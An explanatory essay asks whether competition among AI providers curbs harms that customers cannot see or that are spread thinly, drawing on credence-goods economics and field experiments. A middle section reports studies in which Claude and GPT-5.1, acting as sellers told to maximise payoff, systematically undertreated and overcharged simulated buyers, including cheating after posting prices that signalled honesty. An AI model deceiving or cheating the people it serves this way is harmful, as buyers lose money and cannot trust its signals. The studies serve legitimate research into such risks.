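# Competition between AI providers and the harms that customers cannot see or that are spread across many people

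## What does the argument from competition claim, and what does it concede?

AI providers are the companies that train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sell access to them. Like other sellers, they can harm their customers or bystanders, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because it is profitable. The standard economic argument is that much of this harm won't last, because customers who get a bad deal can buy from a rival next time, and sellers who expect this will try to avoid giving them one. This is a good argument for harms that customers notice, but it is much less clear what competition does about harms they never notice, or harms that fall on millions of people in amounts too small for anyone to bother with.

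### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson, an economics professor, applied this reasoning to AI in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay published in Quillette in April 2023. He opposed a petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research and argued that the most likely future with AI looks like "lawful capitalism", with rapid but mostly gradual change. His argument has four steps.

1. Many organisations supply AI systems, and the best system in each area has many similarly able competitors. Hanson expects this to continue because most innovation in history has come in small increments, and single breakthroughs that change everything at once have been rare.
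2. Law and competition push these suppliers to make their systems behave in civil, lawful ways and to give customers more of what they want than the alternatives would.
3. The values implicit in what an AI does are roughly the ones that its makers and customers choose. Everyday use keeps revealing those values, and testers can put the system in unusual situations to see what it does there. Testing is cheap, and the makers are liable for damages and embarrassments, so they do a lot of it.
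4. When something does go wrong, the makers and their customers mostly pay for it. Both therefore have good reason to keep watching.

Hanson takes a similar view of organisations in general. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as granting that large organisations are hard to control, "but even so competition between orgs keeps them tolerable". He also argues that advertisers have long been able to outwit individuals, and that if anything protects people, it is hearing many competing persuaders and being able to ask others whom to believe.

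Hanson concedes that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers "in ways they can't see", and sometimes leads them to do everyone a little damage, as polluters do. He calls these cases rare and doesn't elaborate.

The concession is short but important, because each half describes a case where one of the argument's steps fails. If customers can't see the cheating, everyday use doesn't reveal it. If the harm is pollution, it falls mostly on people other than makers and customers. The fourth step also has a weakness, because it treats makers and customers as a single party. A customer's loss gives the maker a reason to test only if the customer finds out and does something about it.

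So a lot rests on the word "rare", and Hanson gives no figure for it. It isn't obvious what he would count, either. He might mean that few firms do these things, or that the total loss is small, and the two can come apart: a practice that took one cent from every transaction would be a single practice, and it would be everywhere. (Elsewhere in the essay he would consider extending liability law to failures that hurt outsiders, and he notes that AIs whose work their owners can't follow may serve themselves.)

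### The same economics with worse information

Four years earlier, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, started from the same economics in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* but reached a less optimistic conclusion. They accept that the market argument holds under ideal conditions. If companies and customers both know exactly how much harm to expect from a product, customers will refuse dangerous products or pay less for them, and companies will spend the socially optimal amount on safety. At that amount, one more dollar spent on precaution would prevent exactly one more dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone.

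Real customers know much less than that, so the incentive to be careful has to come from some mix of market pressure, liability law and regulation. Askell and colleagues think that all of these are weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't inspect a neural network, any more than passengers can inspect aviation software, and waiting for failures to show up leaves people exposed. The companies may misjudge their own systems too. Liability law works poorly for harms that many companies cause together, such as the paper's example of a general loss of trust in online sources, because a court could hardly hold any one firm responsible. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and the firms they regulate can move abroad.

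The paper's argument about what competition adds is its most direct challenge to Hanson. Suppose several companies are racing to release a similar system, and coming first is worth more than coming second. One of them cuts its safety testing to save time, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their testing too. They all end up roughly where they started relative to each other, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues compare this with a price war, which sellers would also rather avoid. The difference is that customers gain from a price war, while nobody outside the industry gains from a race to test less.

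An obvious objection is that drug companies also profit from being early, yet don't race each other to the bottom on safety. The paper answers that in established industries, regulation, liability and market pressure have already made firms bear more of the cost of their failures. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement considerably. Both sides can accept that a firm will take care when it bears the losses from its own carelessness and too little care when others bear them, but they disagree about how often the firm bears them.

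The 2019 paper can't settle that, because it has no data on the point and predates the mass market for AI assistants. The race it describes also depends on a first-mover advantage, which the paper acknowledges may not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The paper says it analyzes more pessimistic scenarios. It assumes that companies seek only profit in order to examine a worst case, but says it doesn't consider this assumption plausible.

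### Hidden harms, diffuse harms and externalities

Hanson's two examples, unseen cheating and pollution, are different problems, so separate names are useful. A *hidden harm* is a loss that the customer cannot observe, or cannot trace to the provider, even after using the product. A *diffuse harm* is spread across so many people that no one bears enough of it to act. An *externality* is a cost to people who are neither buyer nor seller.

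The categories overlap. Pollution is an externality and usually a diffuse harm. Overcharging every customer by a few cents is diffuse and probably hidden, but it isn't an externality because the victims are all customers. An externality can also be concentrated and severe. Askell and colleagues mention software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms particular defendants, who had no say in the purchase.

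Whether a harm stays hidden depends a good deal on what is being sold. Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson began this classification in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973) extended it in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which the buyer can judge only after purchase. Darby and Karni added credence goods, such as repairs, which the buyer cannot judge even then. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers still worry after a repair is done and paid for, because the expert may have charged for work that never happened or done work that nobody needed. Economists have formal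 models of when such cheating is profitable.

An AI subscription has features of all three kinds. Its monthly price is a search feature, because anyone can read it before signing up. Whether its code runs is an experience feature, because the customer finds out by running it. Its medical advice is closer to a credence good. Someone who is told that a mole doesn't need a doctor's attention, and who stays well for the next year, still can't tell whether the answer was good or lucky.

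### Four conditions

Competition removes a harm only if customers notice it, trace it to the provider, and can switch or sue, and if doing so costs the provider more than it gained from the harm. That cost usually comes mostly from lost business and rather little from the courts. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, cite earlier research which found that explicit legal threats between business partners were extremely rare. That research also offered some evidence, which Klein and Leffler call sketchy, that firms keep each other honest mainly through the loss of future business.

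When a coding assistant breaks a build, the step that turns source files into a working program, the programmer notices because the build fails immediately with an error message. The fault is usually easy to trace, because version-control software records every change and the programmer can undo the assistant's edits and try again. The customer owns the project's files and can open them in a rival assistant the same afternoon.

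Here is an invented example of the last condition. Suppose the provider has 10,000 subscribers, each worth $20 a month in profit, and saves $20,000 a month by skimping on the tests that would have caught the fault. If 90% of subscribers notice the broken builds, 80% of those blame the assistant, and half of those are free to leave, then 3,600 subscribers leave and the provider loses $72,000 a month, more than it saved. If the fault were subtler and only 5% of subscribers noticed it, with the other shares unchanged, 200 would leave. The provider would lose $4,000 a month and still be $16,000 a month better off. The shares are multiplied together, so one very low share is enough to keep skimping profitable, however high the others are.

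The market for coding tools offers a fair parallel to the visible version of this. According to *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came first and had every structural advantage, but a start-up's product called Cursor still took a significant share of the market from it by shipping better features sooner. Tully and Redfern's firm, Menlo Ventures, has some reason to like this account, since it is a major investor in Anthropic, as Dataconomy notes, and Cursor's early appeal lay partly in offering Anthropic's models. Still, this is the kind of result that Hanson's argument predicts, because programmers could see which tool worked better, and many of them switched.

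### Are there many similarly able suppliers?

Switching requires somewhere to go, and here Hanson's first step is open to a check. The answer depends heavily on what one counts.

ChatGPT is well ahead among the general public. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates for September 2026 by Similarweb, a web-analytics firm: ChatGPT had 56.4% of browser visits to AI assistants, Google's Gemini 25.0% and Anthropic's Claude 9.6%. ChatGPT's share had been 71.8% in October 2025. These figures leave out mobile apps, so the drop may overstate how much the market is opening up. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports a count for July to September that includes apps, made by the marketing agency Graphite, also from Similarweb data. It gives ChatGPT 81.4% and no rival as much as 10%.

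Business customers spread their money more evenly, though surveys disagree about who leads. Tully and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic took 40% of what companies spend on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, 88% in total. A month later, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI first with about 56%. Both groups work for investors in the company they ranked first. Tully's firm has invested in Anthropic, and Wang's, the venture capital company Andreessen Horowitz, discloses that it has invested in OpenAI. The samples differ enough to explain at least some of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 very large companies and left out start-ups, but neither figure deserves much weight alone.

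Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses, declares no such stake and sees actual payments. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October 2026 44.8% of its business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These shares include customers who paid any amount, and many customers pay more than one provider. The customers are also mostly American, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Anthropic had quadrupled its share in the year before it took the lead in April, and Kharazian wrote then that in this industry "newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months".

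*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures the change in market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. In the market for running language models on customers' behalf, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, when the four largest firms still held 81%. The paper calls this "moderately concentrated", which fits the old American antitrust guidelines, but the 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for "highly concentrated" from 2,500 to 1,800.

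"Many" therefore overstates the number of competitors, since three or four firms do most of the business, although their ranking changes quickly. "Similarly able" is somewhat more accurate, though the evidence for it is thinner. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of usage between May and September 2025 in which open models, whose files anyone may download and run, reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones. That figure is a year old and doesn't compare the leading closed models with each other.

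Customers switch providers less freely than one might infer from these numbers. The 2025 data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where a customer can easily send each request to a different provider. Closed models still handled roughly 80% of the text there, at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments of words by which providers bill) against $0.23 for open ones. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found only a weak relation between a model's price and its use, and concluded that closed providers keep some pricing power. A comparison across models of different quality can't really show how customers would respond if one provider raised its price, and by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter's traffic. So people do switch when the price gap is large enough, at least where switching is easy. Switching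 is harder elsewhere. Chat histories are hard to transfer between assistants, and Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising for large companies, although 81% of the companies they surveyed were using or testing three or more families of models.

The programmer with the broken build needs one decent alternative and has several, so there is enough competition in that case. But a dozen more suppliers would make little difference to a customer who can't tell that anything is wrong.

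## Why can a harm survive competition when buyers cannot see it?

Economists have a standard model of a market in which the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer generalized it in their 2006 survey, and several later experiments have run it with the same set of numbers. Those numbers are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows fairly clearly which problems competition solves and which remain.

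### A market with four sellers and four buyers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a market in which four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem, such as a car that makes a strange noise, and it is equally likely to be big or small. Only the sellers can tell which. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either kind of problem, while the cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. Each seller posts a whole-number price for each treatment, and each buyer then picks a seller or stays at home, which is worth 1.6. A buyer who picks a seller has to accept whatever treatment the seller chooses and pay the bill. A seller without customers earns nothing.

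The seller can cheat in three ways. *Undertreatment* means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, so the buyer pays and the car still isn't fixed. *Overtreatment* means giving the expensive treatment for a small problem. *Overcharging* means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. An AI provider would undertreat a customer if it used a small, cheap model to answer a question that needed a large one.

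Suppose first that there are no rules. Once a buyer has walked in, the seller makes the most money by giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price, whatever the problem is. Buyers expect this. The cheap treatment solves small problems, which half of them have, but leaves big ones untreated, so a visit is worth 5 on average, minus the price. It beats staying at home only if the price is 3 or less. The cheap treatment costs 2, so 3 is also the lowest whole-number price that leaves the seller a profit, and all four sellers charge it. Buyers earn 2 on average and sellers earn 1, for a market total of 12.

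If the sellers gave everyone the right treatment, the average cost would be 4 and the market would earn 6 per buyer, or 24 in total. Half of that income is lost because, on average, two of the four buyers have big problems, and each of these cases loses 6. Proper treatment would have created 4 of that, and the seller spends the other 2 on a treatment that does nothing.

An honest seller cannot win buyers by promising the right treatment, because a dishonest seller can post the same price list and make the same promise, and buyers cannot tell the two apart. Having forty sellers instead of four would not change this. If a seller charged a flat 5 and kept its promise, it would earn 1 on average, the same as before, and its buyers would earn 5 instead of 2. But once the buyers had come in, the seller could give all of them the cheap treatment and earn 3 from each. Buyers who expected that would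 expect to earn nothing and would stay at home.

Competition does lower the price. If staying at home were worth nothing to buyers, a single seller could charge 5 for the cheap treatment, and a few rivals would bring that down to 3. Each buyer would gain 2, but the same big problems would still go untreated.

The model assumes that buyers learn afterwards whether their problem has gone away, which people who take medical advice from an AI system may not. A buyer who has a big problem and gets the cheap treatment soon notices, but only after paying. Overcharging is harder to notice, because a buyer who had a small problem and paid the high price for the cheap treatment ends up with a working car and a large bill, just like a buyer who had a big problem and got honest service.

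### Two rules that restore the lost income

*Verifiability* means the buyer can check which treatment the seller delivered, though not whether it was the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with an everyday example, the advice to have your mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The seller then has to charge the price set for the treatment it delivered, so it cannot overcharge. *Liability* means the seller has to solve the buyer's problem but may charge the price of either treatment.

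Verifiability works indirectly, through the prices that sellers post. A seller who posts 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 on each, so it has no reason to choose the wrong one. A seller who posts 5 and 7 earns 3 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so it will give everyone the cheap one. A seller who posts 3 and 9 will give everyone the expensive one. A buyer who knows the costs can therefore tell from the difference between the two prices which treatment a seller has reason to choose. Buyers gain 5 on average from the seller with equal margins and at most 3 from a seller with unequal margins, so they choose the seller with equal margins, and in this case competition does select for honesty.

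| Rule | What sellers do | Price | Average buyer earns | Average seller earns | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Give everyone the cheap treatment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | Give the right treatment | 3 or 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | Give the right treatment, always at the higher price | 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Liability restores the full total of 24 but does not stop overcharging. Sellers bill small problems as big ones, buyers expect this, and the price settles at 5, which is 1 above the average cost. The overcharging doesn't reduce the total because it only moves money between the two sides. Competition lowers the price, since a single seller under the same rule would charge 8, but it doesn't make the bill any more accurate.

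The survey's general result is that markets can discipline experts at no cost under three conditions. Customers have to be alike, getting a diagnosis from one seller and treatment from another has to be impractical, and either verifiability or liability has to hold. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every earlier theoretical paper on credence goods had assumed the last condition, explicitly or implicitly. This literature therefore seems to support an optimistic view of markets only when buyers can check the service or hold the seller to its outcome.

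For verifiability to work, buyers must also work out what the margins imply, and a seller who earns the same either way must choose honesty. The experiments below cast doubt on both assumptions.

### When is reputation enough?

In the cases so far, buyers deal with each seller only once, so sellers have no repeat business to lose. Klein and Leffler argued that the threat of losing repeat business keeps a firm honest if its price includes a large enough premium over cost that the firm would lose more in future sales than it would gain by cheating. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived a similar premium for a competitive market. In that model, sellers of good products first sell at a loss while customers learn about their quality, and the premium later makes up for the loss.

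A simple derivation in the same spirit shows how much detection this takes. It is illustrative, and much cruder than either paper's model. Suppose an honest seller earns a margin *m* from a customer in each period, and cheating adds a gain *g*. The customer detects the cheating with probability *q* and then never comes back. The seller values money one period ahead at a fraction *d* of money today. The future trade that the seller puts at risk is then worth *md* + *md*² + ..., which adds up to *md*/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays if the expected loss of this trade is at least as large as the gain:

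*q* ≥ (*g*/*m*) × (1 − *d*)/*d*

The seller who charged a flat 5 supplies some numbers. Its honest margin is 1 and cheating adds 2. With *d* = 0.95, the future trade is worth 19, so honesty pays if the customer detects cheating with a probability of at least 2/19, or about 0.11. (The threshold is the same for a seller who plans to cheat every period until caught.)

That standard isn't demanding. In this market, a buyer with a big problem always notices undertreatment, and half of the problems are big, so the actual probability of detection is 0.5. Reputation should deter undertreatment comfortably, provided that buyers know which seller they dealt with and the relationship has no foreseeable end. The same isn't true of overcharging. If customers detected a practice with the same gain only 1% of the time, the honest margin would have to be about 10.5 to deter it, which is more than a solved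 problem is worth to the buyer.

Competition has two opposing effects on this condition. It gives dissatisfied customers somewhere to go, but it also lowers the margin, so a seller loses less when a customer leaves. Halving *m* to 0.5 doubles the required detection probability to about 0.21, and once the margin falls below about 0.105, cheating is profitable even if customers always catch it.

Klein and Leffler's answer to this was that sensible buyers will distrust a price that is too low to keep a seller honest. Firms then spend the premium on brand names and other investments that they would lose along with their reputation, and the price stays up. This may well be how some markets work, but buyers have to know roughly what a safe price is, which is a lot to expect. If they simply take the cheapest offer, they will push the margin down until cheating is profitable.

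Reputation can deter a seller from cheating even when each customer is unlikely to notice, because customers talk to each other. Suppose a seller cheats 100 customers and each has a 1% chance of noticing. If those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one notices, and if that customer can convince the others, the seller loses them all. Both conditions can fail for an AI provider, even one with millions of users. If one user can't see a harm because it only shows up in records that the provider keeps, the other users can't see it either. And a single correct complaint may be hard to tell from the many mistaken ones that a large company receives.

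### Why doesn't a rival expose the cheating?

Competitors usually know about hidden charges that customers may overlook, but even an honest competitor may not tell customers about them, although it would seem to have every reason to. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Shrouded attributes are the parts of a purchase that sellers hide while the customer is choosing, such as a hotel's extra fees or the price of ink for a printer.

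Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide, and the hotel charges an extra $30 for parking, which costs it nothing. Half the guests don't think about parking until they arrive, and they pay the fee. The other half know about the fee and park a few streets away, which costs them $5 in money and trouble. The hotel takes in an average of $15 per guest from parking, and competition forces it to lower the room rate by that amount, to $85. So the total is $115 for the unaware guests and $90 for the aware guests, including the $5 for parking elsewhere.

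Now an honest hotel opens next door. It charges $100 with free parking and runs advertisements about its neighbour's parking fee. Unaware guests would save $15 by moving. But anyone who reads the advertisement learns about the fee, and can save more by booking the neighbour's $85 room and parking a few streets away. The honest hotel has therefore paid for advertising that helps its rival's guests save money but gives them no reason to switch.

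Exposure fails in this example because the average hidden revenue, $15 per guest, is more than the $5 it costs an informed guest to avoid the fee. If avoiding the fee cost $20, informed guests would pay $105 at the old hotel and would prefer the honest one. The old hotel earns no excess profit, because competition returns all of the hidden revenue to customers, though not to the same customers who pay it.

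This argument applies only to harms that customers can avoid once they know about them. A hotel guest who knows about the parking fee can park a few streets away, but a customer who learns that a provider is secretly serving a weaker AI model than the one it bills for has no similar workaround and will want to leave. An honest rival would then gain by telling customers about the practice, but, as in the four-seller market, a dishonest rival can claim to be honest too. The argument also assumes that unaware guests are naive. If guests assumed the worst about every fee that a hotel didn't mention, hotels with low fees would mention them.

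### What people do in this market

In 2011, Dulleck and Kerschbamer published an experiment with Matthias Sutter that tested the credence-goods model on 936 undergraduates. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who played 16 rounds for money. The experiment covered all sixteen combinations of four features: liability, verifiability, sellers buyers could recognise from earlier rounds, and competition. Without competition, the software paired each buyer with a seller at random. Sellers who served nobody also received 1.6, so the incomes aren't quite comparable with the 12 and 24 above.

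Liability worked as the theory predicted. In the markets without competition, it raised the share of buyers who traded from about half to more than 80%, and the share of the possible gains that the group earned from under 20% to over 80%. The theory predicted that verifiability would work equally well, but it had almost no effect. Sellers undertreated 53% of the big problems without any rule and 60% with verifiability. This happened because very few sellers posted prices with equal margins across treatments. A large majority posted prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and they then often gave that treatment.

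Adding competition without any rule lowered prices but did not reduce cheating. In the experiment's figures, as reprinted by Erlei and Meub, competing sellers undertreated 73% of the big problems and overcharged in 79% of the cases where they could. Buyers and sellers together earned 13% of the possible gains. Sellers averaged 2.36 per round, while buyers averaged 1.21, less than the 1.6 they would have collected by not trading.

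When buyers could also recognise the sellers, undertreatment fell to 64% and overcharging to 62%. The improvement was much smaller than the reputation condition suggests for a harm that buyers notice half the time. One likely reason is that the game had a known last round. Sellers have no reputation to protect in round 16, so buyers expect cheating then, which removes the reason to be honest in round 15, and so on back to the first round. This unravelling needn't be complete, because Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's theoretical analysis also found equilibria in which some sellers charge 5 for the first nine rounds and buyers accept, since the chance of proper treatment is high enough. Firms don't usually know when their last sale will be, so the experiment probably understates what reputation can do outside the laboratory.

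Verifiability also helped more in competitive markets than in the others. It raised the share of possible gains achieved from 13% to 34%, and to 46% when buyers could also recognise sellers, in which case undertreatment fell to 36%. The 2011 paper's overall conclusion that verifiability has a minor effect at best seems a little harsh for competitive markets, although theory predicted the full gains.

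A newer experiment found much more honesty than the 2011 experiment with students, under the same incentives. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports on single-round markets with about 300 sellers and 300 buyers, recruited online in the United States. Only 15% to 20% of sellers overcharged, and about 30% cheated at least one of their four potential buyers. About two thirds of buyers traded when there was no rule, and about 80% did when sellers were liable. Verifiability again made no real difference. Nobody in these markets had a reputation to protect, so most sellers were presumably honest because they preferred to be. Because behavior differed so much between the two experiments, the model is a better guide to what sellers can get away with than to what they will do.

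### What happens when language models do the selling

Erlei then replaced the human sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and told it to maximise the seller's payoff. Without rules, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Human buyers were warier of it than of human sellers, and 44% to 50% of them traded, compared with 66% in the all-human market. Sellers still earned more with the model, but buyers lost more than sellers gained. A group of four earned between 5.2 and 10, depending on what data the model had seen, compared with 3.2 for human sellers.

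One of Erlei's results fits poorly with the theory of verifiability. After being given 300 examples of choices from the human market, Claude posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it equal margins on both treatments and should signal honesty. Buyers responded to the signal, and 67% of them traded. Claude then gave all of them the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so. The theory assumes that a seller who earns the same either way will be honest, which was true of most of Erlei's human sellers but not of Claude in this case.

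Erlei's most encouraging result is that more buyers traded, and fewer chose selfish AI sellers, when they could see the AI's objective. Human sellers could delegate their decisions to Claude and choose its objective, and most of them did. They most often chose to maximise their own payoff or the total payoff of seller and buyer, while about a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness. Buyers could see the chosen objective in some markets but not in others. With no other rule in place, disclosure raised the share of buyers who traded from 66% to 80%, and the market's income from 52% to 74% of the maximum. The selfish version of Claude attracted 53% of the buyers when its objective was secret, partly because its prices were lower. Disclosure reduced its share to 11% and raised the share of the version that maximised the total payoff from 20% to 58%.

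Competition punished selfish sellers quite severely once buyers knew who they were, but only if buyers had better sellers to move to. In markets where every copy of Claude had the selfish objective, disclosure cut trade from 70% to 56% and left total income about the same. Liability raised market income by about 35 percentage points, compared with about 20 for disclosure.

The disclosures in this experiment were true because Erlei made them so, and the sellers didn't know that buyers might see their choice of objective. Erlei points out that a real seller with a selfish objective would want to announce a generous one, and expects buyers to distrust such announcements unless regulation or something like it backs them. Even a true disclosure can mislead, because maximising the total payoff rules out undertreatment, which destroys value, but permits overcharging, which only moves money. In markets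 where Claude played both buyers and sellers under liability, sellers with this objective overcharged 92% of the time.

Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, play all eight roles, with no human players. In single-round markets without rules, no buyer traded with a seller that had a selfish objective or no stated objective. They then ran 15 markets for each combination of conditions. Each market lasted 16 rounds, and the players could see their own past results. Prices fell over the first few rounds, buyers entered the market, and sellers kept cheating. The human rows in the table are from the 2011 experiment. All the markets in the table are competitive and have no verifiability or liability.

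| Players | Could buyers recognise sellers? | Buyers who traded | Big problems undertreated | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | No | 73% | 73% | 5.35 |
| Students | Yes | 85% | 64% | 5.80 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | No | 77% | 99.8% | 4.66 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | Yes | 88% | 87% | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish objective | No | 67% | 100% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish objective | Yes | 78% | 100% | 4.11 |

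The model buyers were good at getting low prices and bad at almost everything else. They chose the cheapest offers so consistently that a seller with any customers typically had about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two in the student markets. They didn't consider what the prices gave sellers a reason to do, even under verifiability, where they could have worked it out from the price list. Sellers with no stated objective attracted buyers with average prices of about 2.7 for the cheap treatment and 5.5 for the expensive one. Since the treatments cost 2 and 6, these sellers would make money on the first and lose money on the second. Nearly 99% of buyers traded anyway, and every big problem went untreated. Klein and Leffler's argument fails with buyers like these, who see a very low price and don't ask how the seller can afford to be honest.

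Switching sellers didn't help buyers much either. A buyer who recognised the seller that had failed to solve a problem could go to one of three others, but those ran the same model with the same instructions.

Changing the sellers' instructions did change their behaviour. When told to care about fairness or the total payoff, GPT-5.1 left only 2% to 6% of big problems undertreated in the anonymous markets. But it also set prices so low that it broke even or made a loss, which a business couldn't sustain. With verifiability, fair-minded sellers made a profit of 0.85 per round, compared with 0.54 for selfish ones, so decent behaviour was more profitable in at least one setting.

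Erlei and Meub report that reputation made sellers without a stated objective somewhat more honest but made almost no difference to selfish ones. Letting buyers recognise the sellers lowered income per round from 15.2 to 9.8 in markets with selfish sellers, but raised it from 14.6 to 20.2 in markets where sellers had no stated objective.

The income figures are probably weak evidence, however. As the worked example showed, a market can't earn more than 12 per round on average if half the problems are big and sellers leave all of those untreated. The anonymous markets with selfish sellers earned 15.2, which is possible only if buyers there had far more small problems than big ones. The reported prices and trade suggest that about 70% of the buyers who traded had small problems, compared with just under half in the matching markets with recognisable sellers. Much of the apparent harm from reputation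 may therefore come from an uneven draw of problems, so the rates of undertreatment are better evidence.

Simulations like these also call for caution for more general reasons. Erlei and Meub told the model to pretend to be a participant, stay in character and find a strategy, and no one won or lost any money. A model might treat cheating in such a game as part of the game, as people treat bluffing in poker. Results also vary between models. In single-round markets without rules, no Claude buyers traded with a seller that maximised the total payoff, but nearly all GPT-5.1 buyers did, mostly because GPT-5.1 set lower prices as the seller.

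The behaviour of the simulated sellers is less relevant to AI providers than it looks, because the people who run a company decide which model to serve and what to bill for it. The simulated buyers may be closer to real buyers, since companies already offer AI agents that shop and negotiate for their users. An agent that compares prices without inferring anything from them would make its user easier to cheat.

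## How rare are hidden and diffuse harms in ordinary markets?

Hanson's claim that these harms are "rare" is hard to test. Harms that customers can't see won't show up in complaints, reviews or court records, so counting known cases almost inevitably gives too low a number. Economists can partly get around this by sending out undercover customers who already know what they need. The seller believes it knows more than the customer, as it usually does, and the researchers can compare what it recommends and charges with the right answer.

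### What undercover customers found

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on taxi drivers in Athens. Their experimenters took 348 rides in sets of three, with the rides in each set leaving from the same place for the same destination at almost the same time. One passenger named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The second added, in Greek, that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same thing in English. A driver could infer that the second passenger didn't know the route. Because fare rules are the same all over Greece, the driver could also infer that the third passenger probably didn't know those either. Hidden GPS loggers recorded each route, so the researchers could work out the correct fare.

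Kerschbamer and Sutter, who both worked on the taxi study, report its results in their 2017 survey, also called *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Drivers overcharged the English speakers on 23% of rides and the Greek speakers on 6%. An overcharge typically added about €3, or a quarter of the fare. Passengers who said they didn't know the city also got longer detours, but these cost them less than €1 on average.

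Drivers cheated the people who were least able to notice, as the theory predicts. But 77% of the foreigners paid the right fare, even though they would never see the driver again and he would have kept all of any overcharge. Competition can't explain much of that honesty. Athens had plenty of taxis, about 350 for every 100,000 people compared with 280 in London and 210 in Berlin, according to the study's 2011 working paper, but a foreigner who doesn't know he has been overcharged has no reason to prefer another driver.

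In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one test patient to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had a single spot of decay that had not gone through the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines, dentists shouldn't drill such a spot, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. All 180 could examine the patient and see the same X-ray, and 50 (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550. Some wanted to fill one tooth and others six, and together they picked 13 different teeth.

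Disagreement on that scale suggests that some of these dentists were bad at reading X-rays. Money seems to have mattered too, because dentists with fewer bookings recommended more unneeded work. Gottschalk and colleagues found that each extra day of waiting time lowered the chance of an unneeded recommendation by more than one percentage point. The number of dentists nearby, which is the usual measure of competition, had no significant effect. With 180 visits, the study could have missed a modest benefit from competition, but it gives no sign of a large one.

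The patient told some of the dentists that he had also uploaded his X-ray to a website for a second opinion. That didn't significantly reduce the unneeded fillings either.

Garages did worse than either group. In a 2012 study by Henry Schneider, which Kerschbamer and Sutter summarize, a researcher took a car with a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light to garages and asked for a thorough inspection. In about 30% of 91 visits, the mechanics recommended repairs that the car didn't need. In about 80%, they missed at least one of the planted faults. They probably missed faults out of carelessness more than greed, since a mechanic earns nothing from a fault he overlooks, but the customer is still left with the fault.

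Schneider also varied whether he seemed likely to come back. On some visits he had moving boxes in the car and said he was leaving town, and on others he gave a local address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee, which customers can see, from about $60 to $38, but made no difference to the quality of the diagnosis, the recommended repairs or their price. This fits the condition for reputation to work, under which repeat business protects customers only against what they have a fair chance of detecting.

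### When somebody else bears the cost

The customer paid in all of these cases, and so had some reason to be suspicious. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe another experiment, in which researchers took computers with a faulty memory module to 61 Austrian repair shops. The average price was €70 when the customer asked for a bill and €129 when the customer asked for a bill for their insurance. University technicians who later inspected the machines could attribute about a third of the difference to unnecessary repairs. The rest came from billing for more working time.

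Taxi drivers were also more likely to overcharge passengers who mentioned that an employer would pay. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, reports an increase in likelihood of about 13%, though the later survey gives 17%.

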